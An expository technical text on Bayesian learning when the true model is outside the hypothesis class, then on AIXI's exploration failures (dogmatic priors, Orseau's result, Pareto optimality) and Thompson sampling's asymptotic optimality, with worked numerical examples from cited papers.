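Even when one hypothesis is nearest the truth, a predictor may need much more data to find it if the truth is not in its class. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, illustrate this with two hypotheses, that the coin's bias is 0.2 or 0.8. The pair 1/4 and 3/4 behaves similarly. After 50 tosses, the chance that the posterior favours the worse hypothesis of this pair is about 6 percent if the true bias is 0.6, but about 0.004 percent if it is 3/4, which is in the class.

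### What the nearest hypothesis can get wrong

The hypothesis nearest in KL divergence has the lowest expected log-loss in the class, but it may be unreliable for anything else. Demski and Garrabrant note that without realizability, the posterior may oscillate forever, probabilities may be uncalibrated, and estimates of means, hidden variables and causal structure may be badly wrong.

Calibration fails in the example where the true bias is 0.6. The predictor settles on the hypothesis 3/4 and from then on gives heads a probability of 75 percent, but heads comes up 60 percent of the time.

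Means can be wrong because KL divergence depends only on the probabilities of outcomes, and not on how large the outcomes are. Suppose a slot machine sometimes pays one dollar and very rarely a million dollars, and the agent considers two hypotheses about it:

| | Chance of $1 | Chance of $1,000,000 | KL divergence from the truth | Mean payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True machine | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0 | $1,000.50 |
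| Rare jackpots | 0.50 | 0.0001 | 0.0014 | $100.50 |
| Frequent jackpots | 0.45 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | $1,000.45 |

The posterior concentrates on the rare-jackpot hypothesis, whose mean is wrong by a factor of ten. The other hypothesis has almost exactly the right mean, but its log-loss is higher because it assigns an inaccurate probability to the common small payout. A larger jackpot would increase the error in dollars without changing the divergences.

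The opposite can also happen, when a few extreme observations determine which hypothesis is nearest. As Jewson explains, log-loss grows without limit as the probability a hypothesis gives an observation approaches zero, so a hypothesis that fits nearly all the data can have a higher average loss than one that fits most of it less well. Suppose 99 percent of observations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the other 1 percent equal 100. Among normal distributions with variance 1, the nearest has mean 1. That is the correct overall mean, but it is one standard deviation from the centre of almost all the data.

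Estimates of hidden variables can be wrong even if the predictions are perfect. Suppose ten sensors report whether a person is in a room, and all the agent's hypotheses assume that the sensors err independently, but all ten actually display the output of one detector, which is wrong one time in five. The ten readings always agree, so the best-fitting hypothesis is that the sensors never err. This hypothesis gives every pattern of readings its true probability, so its divergence is zero. Yet the agent is certain each time whether the person is there, and it is wrong one time in five.

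Causal conclusions are vulnerable for a similar reason. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2026) discusses a standard method in economics that estimates the effect of a treatment from something that influences who receives it, such as a lottery. The simplest version assumes that the treatment has the same effect on everyone. Suppose a lottery offers places on a training course, and half of the entrants would attend if they won. Attending would raise their pay by 10 dollars an hour and the other entrants' pay by 2. With unlimited data, the method gives an effect of 10, although the average effect over all entrants is 6. The model can fit the observed data exactly, so the mistake cannot be detected from them.

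Economists call the best-fitting value "pseudo-true". Andrews and colleagues ask when a Bayesian who allows for errors in the model and knows the exact distribution of the data would still come to believe in the pseudo-true value. In the problems they study, this requires priors under which the model's errors are negligible, and small changes to those priors can overturn the result. They also construct intervals centred on the pseudo-true value that widen as the data depart further from what the model implies. For every prior in a class with a certain symmetry, these intervals cover the true value at the stated rate, averaged over the prior, however wrong the model is.

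### Credible intervals of the wrong width

A 95 percent credible interval is a range that contains 95 percent of the posterior weight. If a smooth model with finitely many parameters contains the truth, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem implies that about 95 percent of such intervals, computed from repeated large samples, contain the true parameter.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, show that this second meaning no longer holds when the model is wrong, even if the target is only the nearest hypothesis in the class. Their theorem applies to smooth models with a unique nearest hypothesis, where the prior puts some weight around that hypothesis and the model is regular enough for data to distinguish it from the alternatives. The posterior still approaches a normal distribution with the right centre, but its width is generally wrong.

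For a model with one parameter, let V be the curvature of the KL divergence at its minimum, and D the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood for one observation. After n observations, the posterior variance is about 1/(nV), but the posterior's centre varies from sample to sample with variance D/(nV²). If the model is correct, D equals V and the two variances match.

Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a predictor who estimates the mean of a normal distribution and wrongly assumes that its variance is 1. The 95 percent credible interval has half-width 1.96/√n whatever the true variance σ² is, but a valid confidence interval needs half-width 1.96σ/√n. If σ is 3, the credible interval contains the true mean only 49 percent of the time, and if σ is 10, only 16 percent. If σ is 1/2, the interval is twice as wide as it needs to be and almost always contains the mean. More data shrink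 both intervals at the same rate, so these percentages stay the same.

Laplace's rule has the same problem if someone records every toss of a coin twice. The posterior still centres on the correct bias, but it counts N records as N independent tosses when there were only N/2, so its 95 percent intervals contain the true bias about 83 percent of the time.

### A loss bound that needs no true hypothesis

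One guarantee survives without any assumption about the source. For every hypothesis ν in the class and every sequence x,

−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln ν(x) + ln(1/w(ν)).

This is the earlier bound on the mixture's total log-loss, with ν in place of the true distribution. A predictor that gives equal weight to 1/4 and 3/4 loses at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats more than the better of the two, however long the sequence and whatever produced it.

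A similar bound holds for Laplace's rule, although it gives each individual coin a weight of zero. After N tosses, its total loss exceeds that of the best coin in hindsight by at most ln(N + 1). The excess is less than 7 nats after 1,023 tosses, even on the doubling runs.

Demski and Garrabrant interpret the hypotheses here as experts and the posterior weights as degrees of trust in them. They conclude that Bayesian reasoning can make sense without realizability, and that AIXI needs to assume that all the predictors it competes with are computable, not that the world is.

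This argument is correct if the aim is a log-loss close to that of the best available hypothesis. The guarantee is also valuable when the class is as large as Solomonoff's, because it then covers every computable predictor. But when the class is small, the best hypothesis may be useless. On the alternating source, for example, Laplace's rule does about as well as the best coin, which does no better than guessing.

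*Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* gives a more extreme example. The first hypothesis is that a success has some fixed probability θ₀, and the second is that the probability lies below θ₀, with all lower values equally likely. After n successes and no failures, the evidence favours the first hypothesis by a factor of n + 1, regardless of θ₀. If θ₀ is 1 percent, 99 successes in a row yield odds of 100 to 1 in favour of a success rate of 1 percent. The odds only measure how well the two hypotheses predicted the data relative to each other, and both predicted it very poorly.

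The bound also does not guarantee that the predictions converge. The earlier proof of convergence relied on the mixture's expected extra loss never being negative, which is guaranteed only relative to the truth. Relative to a false hypothesis, the extra loss may be positive at some steps and negative at others. Large positive and negative terms can continue forever while their sum stays below the bound, so a predictor that keeps swinging between 1/4 and 3/4 can satisfy it.

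Finally, the bound applies only to log-loss on the sequence that occurs. An agent whose actions influence its data needs a stronger guarantee. Even a passive predictor with low log-loss may have large errors by another measure.

### Regression with too many easy points

Grünwald and van Ommen demonstrated this with linear regression, which predicts a number y from a weighted sum of other numbers, called covariates. In their main experiments, the class contained models with zero to 50 covariates, or up to 100 in a second version. All the models assumed normally distributed noise with the same variance everywhere.

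The true y was 0.1 times the sum of the first four covariates, plus noise. In the control condition, the noise had a constant variance of 1/40, so the model class contained the truth. In the misspecified condition, a fair coin flip determined whether each data point had its covariates and y all set to zero or had noise with a variance of 1/20. The noise variance still averaged 1/40 but was no longer constant, so every model in the class was wrong about the noise.

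The class still contained the correct weights for the covariates. The hypothesis with those weights and a noise variance of 1/40 was the nearest to the true distribution in KL divergence and had the smallest expected squared error. The extra points lay exactly on the correct line, so one might expect them to make learning easier.

Over 30 runs, ordinary Bayesian updating performed very well in the control condition, whether the class allowed 50 or 100 covariates. In the misspecified condition with 50 covariates, its average squared error over the first 100 points was about three times that of the best hypothesis. The posterior favoured models with far too many covariates and overstated the accuracy of its predictions. It eventually recovered, but took much longer with 100 covariates than with 50. This suggests, but does not prove, that the posterior would never recover with infinitely many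 covariates. Grünwald and Langford had already proved such a failure for a more artificial classification problem.

Meanwhile, the mixture's log-loss was very good. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in the journal version of *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, explain how a mixture can have good log-loss but poor squared error. The mixture combines many bad hypotheses that agree closely where the covariates are zero and disagree elsewhere, so its predictions are narrow at those points and wide at the others, much like the true distribution and unlike any single hypothesis in the class. For the first 100 points, the mixture had a lower total log-loss than the best hypothesis. But its average prediction of y, which determines the squared error, was poor.

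When a mixture of hypotheses predicts better than the best single hypothesis, this is called hypercompression. If the best hypothesis were true, the chance that a mixture beats it by 10 nats would be at most e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. A large lead over every single hypothesis is therefore evidence that none of them is true.

Hypercompression requires what Grünwald and van Ommen call bad misspecification, in which some average of the hypotheses is closer to the truth than the best single one. The coin hypotheses 1/4 and 3/4 are an example, because their equal average is the fair coin. Bad misspecification cannot occur if a class contains all averages of its members. For regression, however, such a class would have to allow arbitrary combinations of normal distributions as noise, which is impractical.

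### Learning more slowly from the data

The remedy that Grünwald and van Ommen propose is to give the data less influence. Instead of multiplying a hypothesis's prior weight by the probability it gave to the data, the predictor first raises that probability to a power η, called the learning rate:

w_η(ν | x) is proportional to w(ν) · ν(x)^η.

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the weights never change. Statisticians call the result a generalised, tempered or fractional posterior.

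In the normal distribution example, where the assumed variance is 1 and the true variance is 9, setting η to 1/9 gives credible intervals of the right width. A fixed η helps less with the fair coin and the hypotheses 1/4 and 3/4. Each toss then moves the log-odds by η ln 3 instead of ln 3, which slows the oscillation but does not end it.

Choosing η is difficult because the right value depends on the unknown truth. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, picks the η that gives the lowest expected log-loss on past data when a single hypothesis is drawn at random from the posterior. That loss is low only if most of the weight is on hypotheses that individually predict well. The more obvious Bayesian approach, picking the η whose mixture would have predicted the past data best, fails here because it rewards hypercompression and selects values close to 1.

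In the misspecified experiments, SafeBayes needed about twice as many data points as in the control condition to reach the same squared error. This is about as good as one could expect, since half the points carried almost no information. In the control condition of the main experiment, it did slightly worse than ordinary Bayesian updating. In a simpler example with 100 points, SafeBayes selected a learning rate of about 0.4.

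If η is small enough, the generalised posterior is identical to an ordinary Bayesian posterior over a different class. For each hypothesis ν, the new class contains the true distribution multiplied by (ν/ν*)^η, where ν* is the nearest hypothesis. For ν* the factor is 1, so the new class contains the truth. Realizability therefore holds, and the usual convergence theorems apply. The predictor does not need to know the truth to use this method, because the true distribution cancels when the weights are normalised. Learning is slower by a factor of roughly 1/η.

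Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge, in the supplementary material to their 2017 article, that generalised posteriors cannot handle some problems of misspecification. Jewson points out that a single learning rate cannot in general correct the uncertainty about every parameter. Suppose a model assumes a variance of 1 for two independent quantities whose true variances are 9 and 1/4. Correcting the uncertainty about their means requires a learning rate of 1/9 for the first and 4 for the second.

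Statisticians have proposed several alternatives. *Variational bagging* (2025) uses bagging, which averages the results of fitting a model to many random resamples of the data. Other methods replace log-loss with a loss that is less sensitive to extreme observations. According to Jewson, these may lead to a more useful hypothesis, but the width of the resulting posterior means little until someone calibrates the scale of the loss. He also notes that more data generally do not reduce the effects of a wrong model, and that even very complex models may be wrong.

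Mildner, Giampouras and Damoulas (2025), in *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors Under Prior Misspecification*, change the role of the prior instead. Bayes' rule balances fitting the data against staying close to the prior, as measured by KL divergence. This measure gives an infinite penalty for moving weight to a hypothesis with zero prior weight. Mildner and colleagues use a penalty with an upper limit, which enough data can always outweigh. Under their conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest loss, even if the prior excluded them. Those hypotheses must still be in the class under consideration, because the method cannot add new ones.

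## AIXI: planning with a mixture of environments

In 2000 Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, which extends Solomonoff's predictor to agents that act. A predictor's beliefs don't affect the sequence it sees, but an agent chooses its actions according to its beliefs, and those actions influence its data. AIXI still learns to predict what it observes, but it may never learn to act well, even when the true environment is among its hypotheses.

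The class and the prior weights 2^(−K(ν)) are Solomonoff's, extended from sequences to environments, and ξ is the resulting mixture. AIXI is the policy with the highest value in ξ. Its value after a history h satisfies

V\*(h) = max over actions a of Σ ξ(e | h, a) · [(1 − γ)r + γV\*(hae)],

where the sum runs over all percepts e, r is the reward in e, and hae is the history extended by a and e. If two actions tie for the maximum, AIXI may take either. Because AIXI is incomputable, its class contains no environment in which another AIXI acts.

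### How planning with the mixture values information

The term V\*(hae) uses the posterior weights that the agent would have after seeing e. A plan made with ξ therefore accounts for what the agent will learn and how it will use that knowledge, so AIXI needs no separate rule for when to explore.

Suppose a player faces two arms. Either the first arm always gives a reward of 1 and the second 0, or the reverse, and each possibility has weight 1/2. The player expects 0.5 from the first pull, while someone who knows the environment gets 1. The first pull reveals which arm gives the reward, so the player gets 1 from the second. Over two pulls the player expects 1.5, compared with 2 for someone who knows the environment.

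Now add a third arm that always pays 0.6. With one pull left, the player should take the safe arm. With two pulls left, the possible plans have these values:

| Plan | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Safe arm twice | 1.2 |
| Safe arm, then an unknown arm | 1.1 |
| Unknown arm, then the arm now known to pay 1 | 1.5 |

The best plan starts with an arm that has a lower immediate reward, because the result improves the second choice. If the game goes on forever and the player discounts rewards by γ, trying an unknown arm is worth 0.5(1 − γ) + γ. This exceeds 0.6 only when γ is above 0.2, so a player with a lower γ never tries an unknown arm.

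The difference between the informed and the uninformed player is an instance of a general inequality, which Leike proves for every history:

V\*(h) ≤ Σ w(ν | h) · (best achievable value in ν).

The left side uses one policy for all the hypotheses, while the right side uses the best policy for each. The difference between the two sides is the expected loss from not knowing the environment. It is 0.5 before the first pull and zero afterwards, since the player then knows which arm gives the reward.

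In other environments the loss continues forever. In one of Leike's examples, the first action leads permanently to reward 1 or permanently to reward 0, and two environments differ only in which action does which. An agent that gives them equal weight expects a reward of 0.5 per step. Whichever action it picks, it loses one unit of reward at every step in one of the two environments, and discovering the mistake does not help because the agent cannot undo it.

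### Learning the value of the policy one follows

Suppose the true environment μ is in the class, and the agent follows some policy π. Leike proves that, with probability one, the value of π in the mixture ξ and its value in μ become arbitrarily close as the history grows. This result, called on-policy value convergence, holds for every policy, including AIXI's own.

The proof fixes the policy, so that ξ and μ each give a probability distribution over histories. By dominance, results from sequence prediction show that the two distributions merge strongly, so the largest difference d between their probabilities for any future event goes to zero. The value of a policy is the expectation of its discounted reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. If two distributions differ by at most d on every event, their expectations of such a number also differ by at most d, so the values converge too.

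Weak merging, which covers any fixed number of coming steps, is enough for an agent with a fixed discount factor. This is because nearly all the weight the agent gives to future rewards falls on a limited number of steps. If γ is 0.99, the first 459 steps carry 99 percent of that weight.

The theorem compares the value of a single policy in ξ and in μ, so it does not rule out that another policy would do better in μ. The forecasts merge only for events that can happen while the agent follows π, because the agent has data only about those. For example, the impatient player with the safe arm correctly predicts a reward of 0.6 at every step. One of the other two arms would give a reward of 1, but the player never tries them, so the weights on the two possibilities remain at 1/2 each. An agent that underestimates a policy and therefore does not follow it may never get the evidence that would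 correct the estimate.

### The dogmatic prior

Greater patience does not always solve this problem. Suppose an agent has been pressing one button, which gives a reward of 0.01 each time, and considers two hypotheses about the others. The first, with weight 0.999, is that pressing any other button permanently ends all reward. The second, with weight 0.001, is that every other button gives a reward of 1 each time.

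Staying with the current button is worth 0.01. Pressing another is worth 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.001, so the agent stays. Both hypotheses give probability one to the resulting reward of 0.01, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights at 0.999 and 0.001, and the agent never tries another button.

If the second hypothesis is true, the agent earns one percent of what it could forever, even though the truth is in its class and always has positive weight, and all the agent's predictions about its own rewards are correct. It loses 0.99 in the true environment, but by its own calculation, not knowing which hypothesis is true loses it only 0.00099 on average. This is the difference between the average of the best achievable values, 0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.01099, and the 0.01 the agent expects to get.

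The discount factor does not affect this comparison, because each option leads to a constant reward. Even a patient agent does not explore, because it might lose reward permanently. If, under the first hypothesis, pressing another button lost the agent only that step's reward, a trial would be worth 0.001 + 0.999 × γ × 0.01, which exceeds 0.01 whenever γ is above about 0.901.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI can have beliefs of this kind while giving positive weight to every environment in its class. Their construction starts from any computable policy π, any mixture ξ that gives every environment in the class positive weight, and any small number ε. They define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, and pays nothing for ever after the first deviation. The new mixture is

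ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

The total weight is below one, which the theory permits. ν and ξ give the same probability to everything that happens while the agent follows π. Their posterior weights therefore stay constant at 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. With ε = 0.001, these are about 0.999 and 0.001, as in the button example.

A deviation from π earns nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its value under their mixture is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Following π has the same value under both, and as long as that value exceeds ε, the action π prescribes is the only optimal one. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior because the agent conforms to an arbitrary ideology π to avoid "hell", where the reward is zero forever.

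A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any slot machine arm with a positive expected reward. It can also make AIXI predict bits worse than chance. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and a policy π predicts exactly every third bit correctly. With the dogmatic prior for π, AIXI also gets only a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half. An agent that maximizes only its next reward does learn to predict, because later rewards don't affect its choices.

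Leike and Hutter show that a change of universal computer can harm AIXI far more than it harms Solomonoff's predictor. A program for the original computer needs only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, or about ten when ε = 0.001, to run on the computer that defines the dogmatic prior. Ten extra bits raise the bound on a predictor's errors on a deterministic sequence by ten, but the same change of computer can determine every action AIXI takes.

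Leike and Hutter's indifference prior removes the influence of actions altogether. It applies to an agent that chooses between two actions at each step and cares only about the first m steps. The universal computer reads m random bits, and each bit determines whether one of the agent's actions is swapped for the other before being passed on. Averaged over those bits, the agent's observations in the first m steps do not depend on its actions. Every policy is therefore optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

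### Why AIXI stops exploring

Leike and Hutter choose their priors to make AIXI fail. Laurent Orseau had already proved in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal for any prior with positive weight on all computable environments. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class, its value converges to the best achievable value.

The proof, as Leike presents it, begins with a deterministic environment μ that offers two actions. The first gives a reward of 1/2 each time. If the agent takes the second at time t, it then receives zero reward for so long that only a fraction 1/t of the discounted weight remains afterward. Exploring with the second action at time t is therefore worth at most 1/t in μ.

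Suppose AIXI explored infinitely often in μ. At those times the true value of its policy would approach zero, and by on-policy convergence its estimate of that value would too. But the estimate is always at least w(μ)/2, because the agent could take the first action forever, which is worth 1/2 in μ. The posterior weight of μ never drops below its prior weight w(μ), since μ assigns probability one to everything that happens. AIXI must therefore stop exploring after some time t₀.

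A second environment is identical to μ until t₀, but from then on the exploratory action gives a reward of 1 at every step. AIXI sees the same history in both environments and acts the same way, so its value in the second stays 1/2 below the best achievable forever. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect": the agent eventually decides that its current strategy is good enough and that further exploration is not worth the expected loss of reward.

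No deterministic agent that discounts at a constant rate can achieve convergence at every step in all computable environments. In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, Sunehag and Hutter (2012) therefore do not find Orseau's result surprising. But they point out that Bayesian agents can fail even in a finite class of deterministic environments whose weights are all positive. The two hypotheses about the buttons form such a class.

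For any finite class of deterministic environments that contains the truth, Sunehag and Hutter give an agent that does eventually act optimally. It follows the hypothesis that predicts the highest achievable reward until the data contradict it. In the button example, this agent would immediately press another button. If pressing it ended all future reward, the agent would still count as asymptotically optimal, since no policy could earn anything afterwards. Asymptotic optimality alone is therefore a questionable goal for an agent that may face irreversible losses.

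A Bayesian agent can be asymptotically optimal in a suitable class. In any class that contains μ,

w(μ | h) × (the agent's shortfall in μ) ≤ the expected cost of not knowing.

The right-hand side is the posterior average of the agent's shortfalls in all the hypotheses, and the left-hand side is the true environment's term in that average. In the button example, both sides equal 0.00099 (0.001 × 0.99). With probability one, the posterior weight of the true environment does not go to zero, so if the average goes to zero, the agent's shortfall in the true environment must too.

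Hutter used this argument for finite MDPs in which every policy eventually reaches every state, so nothing is irreversible. The argument requires a discount function under which the agent looks further ahead as time passes. At any moment the agent could forget everything and explore from scratch, and the time this takes becomes a vanishing fraction of the future it cares about. With a constant discount factor the argument fails, and a dogmatic prior can trap the agent even in these environments.

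### Pareto optimality and optimality relative to a prior

Before these results, one argument in AIXI's favour was that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment in the class and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

Every policy π is Pareto optimal in the class, even one that always presses the same button. Suppose instead that some policy π′ did at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history. Consider an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 for ever if the agent takes the action that π prescribes and 0 for ever if it takes any other. A short program can run this environment even if π is incomputable, because the program has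 to store only one finite history and one action. The environment is therefore in the class, and π does better in it than π′, which contradicts the assumption. Leike extends the proof to policies that randomise.

A stronger defence is that AIXI maximises average value under its prior, so any policy that does better in some environments does worse in others by at least as much, when gains and losses are weighted by that prior. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed using a policy's average value under such a prior to measure how well it achieves goals across many environments. This measure is called Legg–Hutter intelligence, and AIXI gets the highest possible score when it is calculated with AIXI's own prior.

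Leike and Hutter reply that this makes optimality subjective. Because discounting makes the distant future negligible, AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior can match the value of any computable policy, in every environment, to within any chosen tolerance. If that policy is very bad, AIXI's score under a different prior is close to the minimum. And any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum under some prior.

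Both sides accept the mathematics. An agent with good reason to assign probability 0.999 to ruin is right not to press the other button, and in this sense the defence holds. But the prior 2^(−K(ν)) comes from a choice of universal computer, not from evidence about ruin. Data eventually override that choice in prediction, but they may not when the agent acts, because the prior then also determines which data the agent gets.

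Requiring the universal computer to be natural might exclude dogmatic priors, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". In 2010, Markus Müller proposed weighting computers by how easily they simulate one another and looking for a stable distribution, but no such distribution exists. One could instead require short translations to and from a reference computer, but choosing the reference computer raises the same problem.

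Leike concludes that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the prior. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, Legg and Orseau, still describe the theory of universal AI as well understood. The negative results are part of what theorists understand about AIXI, so they don't contradict this description. But understanding the theory well does not make AIXI optimal in any sense independent of its prior.

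### Under-learning from a correct model

The agents in the preceding examples fail because they fear permanent losses, because they are very impatient, or because their environment changes after they stop exploring. Recent work in economics shows that a patient Bayesian agent can fail to learn in a much simpler problem, with no traps and no changes. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, study an agent that repeatedly chooses a number x from a bounded interval and observes

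y = α + βx + noise,

where the noise follows a normal distribution with variance 1. The constants α and β never change. The agent does not know them and starts with a normal prior that spreads its weight over all possible pairs. The model is correct, and the true pair is in the class. But the prior is continuous, so no single pair has positive weight.

To separate the slope β from the intercept α, the agent has to vary x. Let V be the precision of its belief about the slope, meaning one divided by the posterior variance. After A observations, counting the prior as a certain number of them, the next action raises V by

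A/(A + 1) × D²,

where D is the distance between the new action and the average of the earlier ones. The agent learns the true slope only if these terms add up to infinity.

Part I covers rules that choose x as a smooth function of the current belief. Kaji and colleagues regard one such rule, maximising the immediate payoff, as natural for automated systems, including AI agents that make a recurring decision for someone. When the belief is close to settling, new data change it only slightly, so the action also changes only slightly, and the information added by that change is proportional to its square. The actions therefore settle before the agent has learned the slope.

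This argument requires the rule to satisfy a condition called transversality, which means that the action must respond to changes in belief that leave the predicted outcome at the current action unchanged. A rule that always steers the predicted outcome to a fixed target violates this condition, and an agent using such a rule may well learn the slope.

*Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026), by the same economists, proves that an agent that plans ahead also fails, even though it values information. The theorem covers any nondegenerate normal prior, any discount factor below one and any policy that is optimal for that prior and discount factor. For almost every pair (α, β) that meets a regularity condition, the agent's estimate of the slope converges to a wrong value with probability one. The condition requires that an agent that knew the pair would have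 a unique best action. That action must either lie inside the interval, with a payoff that curves downward there and responds to the average outcome, or lie at an endpoint towards which the payoff is still rising.

Therefore, any policy with a positive chance of learning the truth at regular pairs is not optimal. In many applications, the regular pairs have prior probability one, so the agent can work out before it starts that its optimal policy will leave it with a wrong estimate.

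In one of their examples, a firm sets the size x of an advertising campaign, observes sales y and receives y − x²/2. Suppose the true intercept α and slope β are both 1. The best campaign is then x = 1, with an expected payoff of 1.5. A firm that believes the intercept is 1.25 and the slope 0.5 chooses x = 0.5. It expects sales of 1.5 and gets that on average, so the data don't contradict its belief. Its expected payoff is 1.375, and it believes that x = 1 would yield only 1.25. Kaji and colleagues call such a match between belief, action and data a Berk–Nash equilibrium. They prove that if the prior is sufficiently concentrated near such a belief, the posterior stays near it with probability as close to one as desired, even though the firm experiments optimally.

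A rough calculation shows why the firm stops experimenting. If it chooses the action that looks best, its expected loss per period from not knowing the slope is 1/(2V). Moving the action by a small amount D costs D²/2 now and raises V by about D². This reduces the loss in each later period by about D²/(2V²), and the discounted total of these reductions is γ/(1 − γ) times that amount. The experiment therefore pays only while V² is less than γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.6 the firm stops experimenting when V is about 1.2, and with γ = 0.99 when V is about 10. A more patient firm learns more, but for every γ below one, further experiments are not worth their cost once V is large enough.

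Kaji and colleagues also simulated the firm with a discount factor of 0.6, in 256 runs of 1,000 periods each. The median final estimate of the slope was 0.53 when the prior estimate was 0.5, and 1.36 when the prior estimate was 1.5. Both priors had V = 4, a standard deviation of 0.5, so the true slope was only one standard deviation from the starting estimate.

The theorem does not bound the size of the final error, which may be small. The agent also never becomes certain of a false slope, because V stays finite and the posterior variance therefore stays above zero. This failure is milder than that of the agent with the buttons, but it can occur without a specially chosen prior or any risk of permanent loss.

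The conflict between learning and optimality disappears if the agent cares only about its average payoff over an unlimited future. If a firm varied its campaign by about 1/√t in each period t, the precision of its slope estimate would grow without limit, because the sum of 1/t grows like ln t. Over a million periods, these experiments would reduce the firm's total payoff by about 7 units.

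## Thompson sampling: acting on one sampled hypothesis at a time

AIXI can leave a hypothesis untested forever, because it averages over all its hypotheses and skips any test that looks bad on average. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for problems like the choice between slot machines, acts on a single hypothesis at a time. Leike gives a version for general environments:

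1. Draw one environment ρ at random, with probabilities equal to the current posterior weights.
2. Follow the optimal policy for ρ for one effective horizon.
3. Update the posterior on everything observed, then draw again.

The effective horizon is the number of steps needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the discounted weight. The algorithm shrinks ε towards zero, so the horizon slowly lengthens.

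The agent follows one hypothesis for a whole horizon because some tests take many steps. Suppose a large reward appears only if the agent presses a button ten times in a row, and the agent gives this hypothesis a weight of 1/2. If it drew a new hypothesis at every step, it would complete a given attempt with probability 1/1024, compared with 1/2 if it commits to one draw.

### How sampling tests hypotheses

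The agent in the earlier example never tries another button, because it gives weight 0.999 to the hypothesis that doing so ends all reward. A Thompson sampler with the same beliefs samples the rival hypothesis, under which the other buttons give a reward of 1, about once in 1,000 draws, and then presses one of those buttons. If the rival hypothesis is true, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step from then on.

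Leike explains the general mechanism by considering an agent that draws a wrong hypothesis. If the hypothesis overestimates the achievable reward, the agent earns less than predicted by following its optimal policy, and the hypothesis tends to lose weight. If the hypothesis underestimates the achievable reward, the agent may earn exactly what was predicted and learn nothing. The agent corrects an underestimate when it draws another hypothesis whose policy works well in the true environment μ, and then earns more than the underestimate predicted. The true environment is one such hypothesis, and its weight does not go to zero, so the agent keeps getting chances to draw it.

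This argument is easy to make precise for deterministic environments. In random ones, a good policy can earn little reward through bad luck, so Leike uses a different proof.

### Asymptotic optimality in mean

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that, for every environment μ in a countable class with positive prior weights,

E[V\*(h) − V(h)] → 0 as the history h grows.

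Here V\* is the best achievable value in μ, V is the value of Thompson sampling in μ, and the expectation is over the histories Thompson sampling produces in μ. Equivalently, the probability that V\* − V exceeds any fixed tolerance goes to zero. An earlier result by Ortega and Braun (2010) needed a finite class and strong assumptions about how the posterior behaves.

The proof uses the positive weight of the truth four times.

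1. Posterior weights are martingales under the mixture ξ, so they converge with probability one under ξ. By dominance, they also converge with probability one under μ. This is the first use of w(μ) > 0.
2. With probability one under μ, the weight of μ does not go to zero. This is the second use. Eventually, nearly all the weight lies on a finite set of hypotheses that includes μ, and each weight in the set stays above some number c > 0.
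3. Fix the agent's policy and compare the forecast of each hypothesis with that of the mixture. The average disagreement, weighted by the posterior, goes to zero in expectation under ξ. Its expectation under μ is at most 1/w(μ) times as large, so it goes to zero too. This is the third use.
4. A freshly drawn hypothesis ρ therefore very probably agrees with μ, to within some small d, about what will happen as the agent goes on sampling. But the agent might draw any given member of the finite set twice in a row, with probability at least c², and then follow that member's policy throughout the coming horizon. So ρ and μ can disagree by at most d/c² about the results of that policy. This covers the policy that is optimal in μ, because μ is in the set, which is the fourth use.
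5. The best policy for μ therefore earns nearly as much in ρ as in μ. The best policy for ρ earns at least that much in ρ, and nearly the same in μ. So the policy the agent follows is nearly optimal in μ.

If c is 0.01, for example, a disagreement of two in a million about the agent's actual behaviour limits the disagreement about any one of these policies to 0.02. The fourth step fails for AIXI because it may never follow the policy that is optimal in μ. Its hypotheses can then make identical predictions about its own future but different predictions about what that policy would earn.

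Convergence in mean allows mistakes to recur forever, as long as they become rare. In Leike's example, the agent can earn 1/2 at every step, but for each time k the class includes an environment in which two exploratory actions in a row lead to a better reward after time k. The agent can never rule out all of these environments, so it keeps testing them. If no better reward exists, the agent should turn back after the first exploratory action, but it is still following the environment it sampled and takes the second. Its value then falls short of the optimum by at least (γ − γ²)/2, which is 0.125 for γ = 0.5. This happens infinitely often with probability one.

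### Two doors, one of which locks

The earlier choice between a permanent reward of 1 and a permanent reward of 0 is like a hall with two doors, one to each reward. The door to the room with reward 0 locks behind the agent for good. The agent also gets no reward in the hall, and it considers each door equally likely to be the trap.

The regret of a policy over m steps is the expected total undiscounted reward of the best policy for those steps minus the policy's expected total. In this example the best policy earns m. If an agent tries the left door first with probability p, its regret is at least pm when the left door is the trap and at least (1 − p)m when the right door is. One of these is at least m/2, and waiting in the hall only increases the regret. So no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, meaning regret per step that goes to zero, in both environments.

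The theorem on Thompson sampling still holds here, because an agent that is locked in has no shortfall.

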